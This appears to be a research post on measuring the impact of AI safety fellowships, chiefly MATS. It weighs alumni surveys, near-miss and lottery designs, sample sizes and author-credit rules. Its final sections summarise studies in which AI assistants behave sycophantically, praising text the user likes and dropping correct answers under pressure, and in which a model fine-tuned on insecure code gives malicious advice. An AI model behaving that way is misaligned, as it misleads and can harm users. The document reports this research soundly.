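Mentors' time has other uses too. For *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues asked mentors how they would have spent that winter without MATS. For 74% of those who responded, mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing outside the program, and 95% said an additional fellow would slow their own work. Some would have mentored for another program, in which case closing MATS might only have moved a project from MATS's list of outputs to that program's.

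The loss to mentors' own research is probably smaller than the gain from the fellows' work. A mentor who gives a MATS fellow the current minimum of an hour a week spends 12 hours over the program, while the fellow works 480. If the fellow would otherwise have done no safety research, the field loses only if the mentor produces more in an hour than the fellow does in 40. For a mentor who gives five hours a week, the threshold drops to eight hours of the fellow's work, and some senior researchers may well be eight times as productive as a beginner. But many mentors also said that the program advanced their own projects.

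Displacement matters most when good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. MATS has said that it is limited mainly by mentors' time, and Rocket and colleagues say that the applicants it narrowly rejected are generally quite talented. Even if the next applicant could have replaced any given fellow, the program as a whole could have a large effect if its money, offices and staff let mentors supervise projects they would otherwise have dropped. When MATS selects mentors, it asks how each would spend their time without its support, and it recognizes that a mentor with plenty of university students may gain little from the program.

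### MATS's 2024 survey

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on a 2024 survey that asked alumni of the first four MATS programs how MATS had contributed to their publications. Fewer than half of the alumni answered. Of those who did, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another effect was speed, with 10% saying that MATS sped up publication by more than six months and 14% saying that it did so by one to six months. 8% said that MATS made the quality "much higher". These figures add up to 110%, so some people must have chosen more than one answer.

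The 78% is probably a share of the roughly 49 respondents who had published, or about 38 people, because 78% of all 72 respondents would be 56, more than had published. On the same assumption, five reported a gain of more than six months, seven a gain of one to six months, and four a much better publication. Those 38 people are about half of the respondents and a quarter of all the alumni MATS tried to survey, so the figure does not mean that 78% of fellows owe a publication to MATS.

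Combining "possibly" with "probably" makes the figure even harder to interpret. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that her paper depended on MATS can truthfully answer "possibly". Suppose that "possibly" means a 25% chance on average and "probably" means 75%. If all 38 people answered "possibly", we would expect nine or ten of them to have had no publication without MATS, compared with 28 or 29 if they all answered "probably". The effect could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 58% of those who had published, and the combined figure would still be 78%. Reporting the two answers separately would narrow the range, and asking each person for a percentage would avoid the problem.

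A fellow can judge what she would have done herself, but she is less likely to know whether her mentor had another person in mind, so her answer will usually miss displacement. If two fellows who wrote a paper together both credit MATS with it, the survey counts the paper twice. Alumni may also exaggerate the program's role out of gratitude, or play it down out of pride in their own work.

The comments that utilistrutil quotes are often more informative than the percentages. One alumnus was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a project for their doctorate at Imperial College London, a change of subject that could affect years of work. The founders of Timaeus, a research organization, had an agenda that came out of the program. One of them said MATS's influence was "very hard to say", but thought that something like the agenda would probably have come about anyway, more than a year later.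 The program also had drawbacks. One person complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took a good deal of time away from research, and another would probably have become a better engineer by staying in an engineering job.

People also find it hard to quantify the help they received. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, the median fellow told MATS that research managers had helped them accomplish 10% more and had saved them 10 productive hours. Ten hours is 10% of two and a half weeks of full-time work, but the program lasted much longer. Both answers could be right if the managers mainly helped fellows choose better experiments, but the fellows may have been guessing.

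In a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. They most often named better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concludes that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if the last three answers are combined, for a total of 75 mentions. The distinction matters for research output because better skills should lead directly to better papers, whereas a stronger résumé mainly helps with getting a job. MATS cautions that these answers are the alumni's subjective views, not a controlled estimate.

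### What fellows would have done instead

Asking fellows what they would otherwise have been doing is easier than asking what research they would have produced. At the start of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked its 63 fellows what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS did not exist. Rocket and colleagues report that 24% would have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

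Up to 37% of the fellows would therefore have done alignment research anyway. The retrospective is inconsistent about whether fellows could choose more than one answer. If they could, the share may be as low as 24%. Seven of the eight who expected to have a mentor were students, who can often find one at their university. One fellow expected to do "similar research but more independently and with less mentorship", so the program may mainly have made that person's work better or faster.

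These answers allow a rough estimate of the program's effect on publication. In MATS's tracker, 65% of this cohort's fellows had published by May 2026. If all of the 37% and nobody else would have published without MATS, the publication rate would have been 28 percentage points lower without the program. If only half of the 37% would have published, the difference would be about 46 points.

This calculation probably overstates the effect, because the fellows described what they would have done for one winter, while the tracker covers more than two years. Someone who would have spent that winter at a technology company might have joined a different fellowship in the summer. Others might have published papers on subjects outside alignment, which the tracker could also count. But some fellows may have been too optimistic about their alternatives. One named a job as a research engineer at an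 AI laboratory, but admitted that this "may not have been realistic".

Another fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship, which ran in Berkeley at the same time, or continued a doctorate if that wasn't possible. MATS's effect on this fellow depends on whether Astra exists. If two similar programs would each take most of the other's fellows, closing only one would reduce research output slightly, but closing both might reduce it a great deal. The sum of the programs' separate effects would then underestimate their combined effect.

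### Fellows who would have come without a stipend

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, calls this possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report. She argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting the result as the effect of the program.

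Her conclusion may be right, but the stipend question is weak evidence for it. An alumnus who says he would have come unpaid is still imagining a winter at MATS, with a mentor, an office, housing and food, rather than a winter without it. In an earlier survey, in which 35% said they would have come for free, MATS asked some of the alumni who had given low figures to explain them. Rocket and colleagues report that these alumni mentioned those benefits, along with savings, other funding and jobs to return to. Having savings is little evidence that someone could have written the paper alone. Willingness to come unpaid could even be evidence against her conclusion, since someone who could have published just as easily at home would have less reason to give up months of pay.

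Rocket and colleagues also warn that alumni answered knowing what the program had been worth to them, which applicants cannot know in advance. People who found the stipend too low never became alumni, so they are missing from the survey.

MATS could test the argument with its existing survey answers, because the same people answered the questions about stipends and publications. About 22 of the 72 respondents would have come unpaid. If Thomas-Walters is right, they should be less likely than the other 50 to say that their publication depended on MATS. But if about two-thirds of each group had published, the comparison would be between only 15 people and 34, and the gap would have to be around 30 percentage points to be unlikely to occur by chance.

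Even if all 22 would have published anyway, MATS might have improved their work or helped them finish it sooner, and there would still be the other 50 to consider. The answers are better evidence about how much to pay fellows than about how MATS affects their research. After the earlier survey, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more fellows.

### An audit of 17 programs

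Thomas-Walters made her argument about stipends in an audit of 17 programs that train people for AI safety work, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and says she has no stake in any of the programs. She used AI to find and extract what each program had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

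| What the program publishes | Programs (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about its methods next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every program that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own reports. Thomas-Walters also found nothing on job-market displacement, meaning whether an employer that hired a fellow could have found someone equally good. Finding out would require asking employers, just as finding out about displaced projects requires asking mentors.

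Checking by hand would catch figures that the AI copied wrongly, but not reports that it never found. The zeros in the table are therefore less certain than they look, because a single overlooked study would change a zero to a one. The zero for MATS is probably correct, since Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit at length and defended the program with its 2024 survey, not with a published comparison group. The audit also covers only public information, so we cannot tell from it how many programs have evaluated themselves in private. Some of the 17 are mainly courses or career programs, for which research output is a minor concern.

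Thomas-Walters thinks the programs with the most money publish the fewest details. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, yet it is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. She quotes the assessors' warning that researchers who seemed to progress because of the camp "may not have needed" it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has raised $35 million. It says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define such a role or give the number of graduates. MATS does not fit this pattern well, because Kidd says it has the most money of these programs and Thomas-Walters herself found it among the most transparent.

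### Replies to the audit

Kidd explained AI Safety Camp's openness differently. He believes the camp commissioned its assessment because it had struggled to raise money, and that better-funded programs had little reason to do the same. He may well be right, but that would support the complaint that funders have not demanded such evidence.

He also argued that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they get there. This goal is reasonable, but it makes acceleration the main thing to measure, and only about a quarter of survey respondents who had published reported that MATS sped up their publication by at least a month. The true share may be higher, since people who thought their publication would never have existed without MATS might not have said how much sooner it appeared. Thomas-Walters replied that a focus on speed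 could make evaluation easier, because the date of a person's first job can be observed and compared with the dates for people who did not attend. Preprint dates could be used in the same way for research.

Kidd's best argument is that fellows choose MATS over their alternatives. MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a leading safety organization, so presumably the strongest fellows would take such a job if they could get one. Their choice suggests that they expected to gain from the program, but it does not show how much of that gain was research, since a fellow might come for the contacts and write the same paper she would have written elsewhere.

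Another commenter, who works with evidence from global health, thought the survey was well done but said that participants' opinions are among the weakest forms of evidence. In that field, the commenter would want stronger studies before anyone spent millions on a program. A different commenter was impatient with the exercise and insisted that the programs work and certainly aren't hurting anyone. But even a program that harms nobody uses money and mentors' time, and nearly all of MATS's mentors said that another fellow would slow their own research.

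Kidd said in his replies that Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds MATS, had carried out several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had never shared them publicly. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees, and he doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better. Critics answered that looking for the best available grant is a different task from measuring what a program caused, and that few people in AI safety are trained in evaluation. Kidd then agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable. He said the difficulty would be finding evaluators who know AI safety well enough, because nobody can observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term and more visible measures may mislead.

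Applicants and other funders cannot tell whether an unpublished evaluation, however good, used a comparison group or only another survey. The funder's public case for fellowships does not establish what fellows would have produced anyway. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025), a staff member at the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, reports being surprised by how high the return on such programs was "after digging into the numbers". The post cites rapid growth in fellowship applications and fierce competition among employers for a small pool of qualified people. Growth in applications shows that more people want places, but not how much a fellowship adds to their research.

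ML4Good, which runs eight-day training camps and was not among the 17, says the audit nudged it to release an impact assessment. It had written the assessment for a funding application and kept it private. The document gives the survey's response rate and a full cost per outcome, and attempts an estimate for people who did not respond. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the camps but before surveying alumni. It has no comparison group yet, but it aims to follow up rejected applicants or use another comparison for its next cohort.

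## Comparing fellows with applicants who were turned away

A program can't observe what its fellows would have done without it, but it can look up what rejected applicants went on to do. The difference between the two groups' later publications would be a fair estimate of the program's effect if they had been equally promising when they applied, but fellows were usually more promising because programs try to admit the people most likely to do good research. A simple comparison therefore suffers from selection bias, because it attributes to the program a difference that existed before the program began.

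### How much of a gap selection can create

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places. A hundred of them are strong researchers who would each have a 60% chance of publishing within 18 months without the program, and the other 900 would each have a 15% chance. The program admits 80 of the strong researchers and 20 of the others. Even if it has no effect, we would expect 51% of its fellows to publish, compared with 16% of the people it rejected, a gap of 35 percentage points that comes entirely from selection.

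Applications to MATS seem to contain information about who will publish. In MATS's tracker analysis, models based on application features ranked a fellow who published above one who did not 72 to 78% of the time. This is equivalent to an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.72 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested each model on the same people it used to fit the model. They are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.97 for the 21 people in cohort 8.0.

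Existing publications were the strongest predictor in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, so some of those fellows would probably have published again without MATS.

A program could compare fellows with rejected applicants who had similar publication records. This would remove some of the bias, but mentors also learn about applicants from interviews and work tests. If mentors preferred the applicant who asked better questions, a fellow and a rejected applicant with identical records would still differ in a way that might affect their research.

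### Three fairer comparisons

A near-miss comparison compares applicants who were barely admitted with applicants who were barely rejected. Suppose a program takes the 50 lowest-ranked applicants it admitted and the 50 highest-ranked applicants it rejected. Before looking at any results, it chooses an outcome, such as a preprint within 18 months of the decision, and publishes its plan. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in then searches for all 100 names. If 28 of the admitted applicants and 20 of the rejected ones have a preprint, the estimated effect of admission is 56% minus 40%, or 16 percentage points.

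This comparison estimates the effect on people near the line. It assumes the two groups would have published equally often without the program, which is plausible if the program can hardly tell them apart. Early judgements of junior researchers are unreliable, as the senior researcher's changing ratings of 60 people illustrated. But some bias will remain because the program did prefer the people it admitted. Including applicants further from the line would give a larger sample but increase the bias.

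A regression discontinuity aims to remove this remaining bias. It needs a numerical score and a cutoff that determines who gets in. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. An analyst plots the share of applicants who published against their score, then fits one line to the applicants below 70 and another to the rest. Both lines will probably slope upwards, since better applicants publish more. If the lower line reaches 42% at a score of 70 and the upper line starts at 55%, the estimated effect is 13 percentage points.

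The estimate applies to people who score about 70, and it assumes that nothing except admission changes abruptly at that score. The estimate would be wrong if reviewers raised their favourites from 69 to 70. The analyst can look for this by checking whether publications from before the application also jump at the cutoff, since the program can't have caused those.

Sometimes a score affects admission without fully determining it. If crossing the cutoff raises the chance of admission by 40 percentage points and the publication rate rises by 6 points, the effect of admission is 6 divided by 0.4, or 15 points. This method, called a fuzzy regression discontinuity, also assumes that crossing the cutoff affects publication only through admission.

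In a lottery, the program picks a pool of qualified applicants, perhaps 240 for 120 places, and then draws the winners at random. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so there is no selection bias. The difference in their publication rates estimates the average effect of an offer across the whole pool, including its strongest members. The program should count everyone who won the draw, even those who turned down their place, because they may differ from those who accepted.

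Even with a lottery, the analyst has to search equally hard for both groups' papers. The result would also be misleading if losing the draw discouraged people from doing research, because part of the gap in output between the groups would then come from that discouragement.

### MATS's summer 2026 applicants

According to MATS's summaries of its summer 2026 selection, about 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached mentor review and about 120 received offers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has more exact figures.

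| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |
| Went on the waitlist | 63 |

The count of 804 is probably higher than 600 because it includes people who reached mentors by routes other than a high score. For experimental research, a language model graded applications against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into a score from 0 to 4. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The highest scorers went on to the mentors.

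This cutoff was not applied strictly, so it is less suitable for a regression discontinuity than it looks. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 16% of applicants in the lowest fifth by score reached the mentors, as did 58% in the second-highest fifth and nearly everyone in the highest. Some got through because of an excellent coding test or a recommendation for a particular stream.

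Crossing the cutoff may also have made little difference to an applicant's chance of admission. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the experimental applicants who reached mentors into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, compared with 38% of the highest. MATS concludes that mentors rank almost nobody below a certain score, but the results are too uneven to establish this.

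MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the regular way. This looks like better evidence for a floor than it is, because those 14 scored 0.06 on average, far below the 1.78 average of the people MATS turned down at that stage. So they were not people who had just cleared the cutoff, and they may have advanced through another research track.

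Two-thirds of the applicants whom mentors ranked received offers. If the 19% figure holds for applicants just above the cutoff, crossing it would raise the chance of an offer by about 13 percentage points. If MATS raised its fellows' publication rate by 15 points, the rate at the cutoff would then jump by only 2 points, which is too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

The final decision offers a more promising comparison, but it has no common score or cutoff. Each stream ranks its own applicants, and the matching process then takes applicants' preferences into account. The fourth person on a list gets an offer if the stream has five places but may not get one if it has three. Selection criteria also differ between streams. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the central score with the rankings of 25 streams, which ranked between 5 and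 24 people each. The correlation ranges from 0.88, where mentors ranked people in almost the same order as the score, to −0.60, where they tended to prefer people with lower scores. Some of this variation is chance because the lists are so short.

A comparison within streams would deal with many of these differences. For each stream, an analyst would compare the lowest-ranked applicant who got a place with the highest-ranked applicant who did not, then average the differences over all the streams. Some subjects are easier to publish on than others. Suppose 80% of people who want to run quick experiments on language models publish, with or without MATS, but only 30% of people who want to do mathematical theory do. If most of the near misses had applied to theory streams, a comparison that ignored streams would make MATS look effective even if it had no effect on publication.

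An applicant who narrowly missed out on one stream may have received an offer from another. The analyst should still count that person as rejected by the first stream, but adjust for the other offer, as in a fuzzy regression discontinuity design. Leaving such people out would remove some of the strongest near misses and exaggerate the program's effect. The analyst could use the central score to check the pairs. If those who narrowly got in scored much higher than those who narrowly missed out, the pairs would be poorly matched.

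### How many people a study needs

Suppose 40% of near-miss applicants publish and the program would have raised their rate to 55%. A study should have a good chance of detecting this, conventionally 80%, which is called its power. It should also have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the program has no effect. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.40)² ≈ 170.

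The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much each group's rate varies by chance. The effect is squared in the denominator, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

| Publication rate rises from 40% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1,530 |
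| 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 170 |
| 60% | 95 |

If MATS compared the 126 applicants who received offers with the 63 it waitlisted, it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a 15-point effect. The study would have 80% power only if the effect were about 21 points or larger. If MATS found a gap of 9 points, the 95% interval would run from about −6 to 24. That result wouldn't show that the program doesn't work, because it would also be compatible with a large benefit.

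A comparison within streams would have an even smaller sample. With one pair from each of the 25 streams, MATS would need seven cohorts to reach 170 people per group. Two pairs from each stream would reduce this to four cohorts, but the people in each pair would be less alike.

A regression discontinuity needs more people because it estimates the publication rate at the end of each fitted line, where the line is least certain. If scores are spread evenly, the variance of that estimate is four times that of a simple average. The required sample therefore rises from 170 people per group to about 680 on each side of the cutoff, all with scores close enough to it for a straight line to be reasonable. At MATS's central cutoff, detecting a 2-point jump would take about 9,500 people on each side even without this fourfold increase, but only 1,683 people applied for experimental research.

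Pooling several programs is probably the quickest way to get a large enough sample. An analyst would compare near misses with fellows within each program and cohort, then average the results. The comparisons should stay within cohorts because competition changes. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports 878 applicants for the winter 2024–25 cohort and 2,210 for summer 2026, so near misses from the two cohorts may differ a good deal.

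But a pooled average could hide large differences between programs. If half the fellows were in programs that raised the publication rate by 25 percentage points and the other half in programs that raised it by 5, the pooled estimate would be 15. A funder would know that the programs work on average but not which to support.

### Are the top few fellows the ones who matter?

Near-miss studies leave out the strongest fellows. Someone who has worked with ML4Good made this objection, saying that its camps of about 15 people are mostly run for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 together. If so, a program could have almost no effect on its fifteenth-best participant and still be well worth funding.

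Thomas-Walters, who proposed a regression discontinuity in her audit of the programs, replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. This is plausible but untested. The strongest applicants might also gain the most from a very good mentor.

Programs are not very good at predicting who the top few fellows will be. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tried to predict how mentors would rate fellows during the program. Information from applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. MATS calls fine-grained ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". Some of the best fellows were therefore probably close to being rejected. The person from ML4Good couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth, but in a camp of 15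 the bottom tenth is only one or two people.

A near-miss study is also the right one for some decisions, such as whether to pay for 140 places instead of 120, where a funder needs to know what the program does for the next 20 applicants. Deciding whether the program should exist at all requires an average over all the fellows, which a lottery could provide. Even with a lottery, a study of publication rates would count a fellow who transformed a field the same as one who wrote a single minor preprint.

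### Would mentors accept a lottery?

A commenter with experience in global health suggested that MATS randomize admission among its best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd of MATS doubted this would be worthwhile. He said mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want to work only with the strongest applicants. He also thought AI might match human abilities in general within only a few years, so wasting good mentors' time on slightly weaker fellows could do serious harm.

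Randomizing all the offers would be hard on mentors. If MATS had drawn its 126 offers at random from the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked, every mentor would have got someone they ranked, but each mentor's first choice would have had a one in three chance of getting no offer.

A lottery for only each mentor's last place would interfere much less with mentors' choices. Each mentor would choose most fellows as usual, then name two applicants who seemed about equally good for the final place, and MATS would toss a coin. Mentors would give up very little, because they would have no clear preference between the two. If 50 of MATS's 100 mentors agreed, each cohort would provide 50 pairs, and four cohorts would provide enough pairs to detect a 15-point effect. The result would apply only to applicants near the cutoff, as in a near-miss comparison, but randomizing would remove the selection bias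 that remains in that comparison.

Some people also thought a lottery would be unfair to applicants. Others replied that rankings of good applicants are mostly noise, and that a lottery is fair if the program announces it in advance. One suggested giving applicants who lost the lottery a certificate saying they had qualified. This would be kind, but if the certificate helped them find a mentor elsewhere, the study would underestimate the effect of MATS.

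### Would the results come too late?

Kidd pointed out that MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and influential research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program. A lottery for a cohort starting in January 2027 might not produce useful findings until late 2028, which is a good reason not to rely on lotteries alone.

A retrospective study avoids the delay, because applicants from 2024 and early 2025 have already had time to publish. Programs already have the applicants' records, and most papers are public. No program would have to admit different fellows or change mentors' plans. MATS would have to look up the rejected applicants, since its tracker covers only alumni, and would need their consent or another lawful basis for using their applications this way. It should also publish its analysis plan first. Otherwise it could run the study privately and release the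 results only if it liked them.

### Rejected applicants who join other fellowships

Rejected applicants can get similar help from another program, which narrows the difference between them and fellows. To see how often people attend several programs, Christopher Clay went through hundreds of LinkedIn profiles by hand for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. The dataset covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, 80 before, 72 after, and some both before and after. Of the 218 people from MATS, 33 had done another fellowship before and 15 (6.9%) after. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 17 of 84 (20.2%) went on to another.

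Clay's figures are only a rough guide to what near-miss applicants do, because the dataset contains no rejected applicants. Someone who has narrowly missed a place has more reason to apply elsewhere than someone who has just finished a fellowship. The dataset also includes people still in their programs, who have had no chance to do another. In addition, people often leave less prestigious fellowships off their profiles.

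If 20% of narrowly rejected applicants joined an equally effective program, a 15-point effect would shrink to a 12-point difference, and a study would need about 270 people per group to detect it instead of 170. If half of them did, it would need about 690. The smaller difference measures what MATS adds to an applicant's other options, but it doesn't show what would happen if every fellowship closed.

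Many rejected applicants also return to the same program. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of the summer 2026 applicants (26%) said they had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 86 of the 188 ranked applicants who answered the question (46%). Most had presumably been rejected the first time.

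The analyst should keep each person in the group that the original decision put them in, even if they were rejected and later got in, and record any fellowship they did later. Those who later got in were probably among the best of the rejected applicants, so dropping them would make the rejected group look weaker and MATS look more effective than it is.

### Evidence from other research awards

None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants, but economists and sociologists have made such comparisons for other awards. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) analyzed all applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A regression discontinuity and an ordinary regression both showed that a fellowship led to about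 one extra publication over the next five years, a 20% increase from a baseline of about five.

A companion study, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), found that a standard NIH research grant worth about $1.7 million also led to only one extra publication over five years. One likely reason is that good researchers who are turned down for one grant find other funding and continue their work.

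Studies elsewhere have found even smaller effects. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that early-career grants increased recipients' later research income but made no overall difference to their other academic outputs, though women who won awards did gain citations. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian winners with rejected applicants and found no additional growth in the winners' publications or citations. Its author found a small benefit after combining the Russian data with studies from four other countries, but attributed it to the winners having published more from the start. A simple comparison of MATS fellows with rejected applicants would have the same bias.

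*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants for an early-career award in the Netherlands who scored just above and just below the cutoff. The funder interviews candidates, ranks them by weighted average score and gives the award only to those above the cutoff, according to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*. Although the two groups had almost identical scores, the winners accumulated more than twice as much funding over the next eight years. The study shows how one award can lead to more, but not that the winners did better research, because it measured funding. Similarly, a fellow who gets a research job because MATS is on her résumé may publish more for years, even if she learned little there.

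The Scientist's *Study* explains that part of the Dutch gap arose because people who missed the award became less likely to apply for other funding. A near-miss study of fellowships could have the same problem. Suppose an applicant gives up safety research because MATS rejected her, but would have carried on if MATS had never existed. The study would count the papers she didn't write as a benefit of the program, even though MATS had reduced the amount of research.

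Rejection may also appear to help applicants. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that NIH applicants who narrowly missed a grant later outperformed those who narrowly won, despite receiving $0.29 million less in funding over the first five years. Failure may have taught them something or made them work harder, or the less determined applicants among them may have given up, leaving a stronger group. A study of fellowships should therefore follow everyone who applied, including those who left research, and count people with no papers as zeros.

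These results are useful for choosing a method, but they are a poor guide to the size of an AI safety fellowship's effect. NIH postdoctoral fellows already have doctorates and usually a place in a laboratory, and their awards typically last for years. A software engineer whom MATS rejects may stay in software, so a fellowship could make a larger difference to whether that person ever writes a safety paper. But a three-month program has much less time to change anyone's output, and the strongest fellows, like NIH applicants, may have other good options.

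Jacob and Lefgren found that NIH fellowships raised fellows' output by about 20%. If an AI safety fellowship raised a 40% publication rate by the same proportion, the new rate would be 48%. A study comparing narrowly accepted fellows with narrowly rejected applicants would need about 600 people per group to detect that difference. Even if every fellow counted as narrowly accepted, reaching 600 fellows would take five cohorts as large as MATS's in summer 2026.

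## Dividing credit among fellows, mentors, hosts and programs

A study of rejected applicants could show how many extra papers a program causes, but each of those papers would still be the work of several people and organizations. A funder that gives separate grants for a fellowship, a mentor's laboratory and computing may receive three reports that list the same paper, and then has to work out what each grant contributed.

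### Four ways to count authors

Full counting credits a whole paper to every author and to every program with a fellow among the authors. It is the right rule for counting the papers a program's fellows worked on, but adding up several programs' totals will count shared papers more than once.

Fractional counting usually splits a paper equally among its authors, so the shares add up to one. But a person who ran every experiment gets the same share as one who commented on a draft. Equal splitting also discourages collaboration. Leila's study of planted bugs had three authors, two of them fellows, so her program would get two-thirds of a paper. If the mentor had brought in a security expert as a fourth author, the study might have got into the main track, but the program's share would have fallen to half.

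Another option is to weight authors by their position in the list. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. People who shared the main work often mark themselves as equal contributors, though one of them still has to be listed first. Harmonic weighting gives the first author a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then divides each weight by the total. With five authors, the first gets 44% of the credit and the last gets 9%. That is very little for a supervisor, so an evaluator might raise the last author's weight. If the first and last authors each counted twice as much as each of the others, the last of five would get 29%.

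A contribution statement, in which the authors describe who did what, is more informative than any of these. Many journals ask for one that uses CRediT (Contributor Roles Taxonomy), a standard list of 14 roles that includes conceptualization, software, formal analysis, supervision and funding acquisition. For Leila's study, the mentor would be credited with conceptualization and supervision, Leila with software and investigation, and Tom with formal analysis. CRediT does not set how much each role is worth, so anyone who wants to turn a statement into a number has to decide that themselves.

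### Four papers from MATS's list

The choice of rule makes a large difference to four well-known papers on MATS's research page, which lists a paper if at least one author was a fellow. The sparse autoencoder paper has five authors, and MATS names only Hoagy Cunningham as a fellow. The sycophancy paper has 19, and MATS names only Meg Tong. The activation engineering paper has seven authors, three of whom were fellows: Lisa Thiergart, David Udell and Ulisse Mini. *Emergent Misalignment*, which found that a language model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, has eight authors, including the fellow Daniel Tan.

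| Paper | Fellows among authors | Full counting | Equal fractions | Harmonic weights, preprint order | Harmonic weights, latest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Sycophancy | 1 of 19 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Activation engineering | 3 of 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Emergent misalignment | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Total (from unrounded shares) | | 4 | 0.81 | 1.12 | 0.80 |

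MATS gets credit for four papers under full counting, but its fellows' shares total less than one paper when credit is divided equally among coauthors. A program whose fellows wrote a single paper without outside coauthors would rank below MATS under full counting but above it under equal division.

The last column differs from the one before it because the author order changed on two of the papers. Cunningham moved from first author on the sparse autoencoder preprint to second on the conference version, behind Robert Huben. Tan was second of eight authors on the emergent misalignment preprint. When *Nature* published the work in 2026, he was fourth of nine, according to the reference list of *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

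Harmonic weighting therefore halves the credit of both fellows, although the work they had already done had not changed. Other authors may have done more of the later revisions, or the original order may have been partly arbitrary. In their preprint, Huben and colleagues mark Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs as equal contributors. Splitting the weight of the first three positions equally among them would give Cunningham 27% of the credit for the paper instead of 44%.

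A program might also claim its mentors' shares. All four papers have an author who has mentored for MATS: Lee Sharkey, Ethan Perez, Alex Turner and Owain Evans. If MATS added the mentors' equal fractions to the fellows', its total would rise from 0.81 to 1.33. The claim is reasonable if the mentor took up the project because of MATS. It is weaker for Perez, who had published on sycophancy in 2022 and could have continued that work at Anthropic without a fellow.

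### Where equal fractions mislead

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) shows how far an equal fraction of the credit can be from a fellow's actual share. The paper marks Mrinank Sharma and Tong as equal contributors and states what each author did. Sharma led the project, wrote much of the paper and analyzed how human preferences encourage sycophancy. Tong ran most of the tests of whether AI assistants are sycophantic, helped analyze the human preferences and contributed to the writing.

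Tong's tests make up a substantial part of the paper. In one, the assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, and were more positive when the user claimed to like the text. In another, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a third, the assistants often agreed with users who attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet. Tomasz Korbak did the initial experiments and the analysis for a fourth test, in which the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?"

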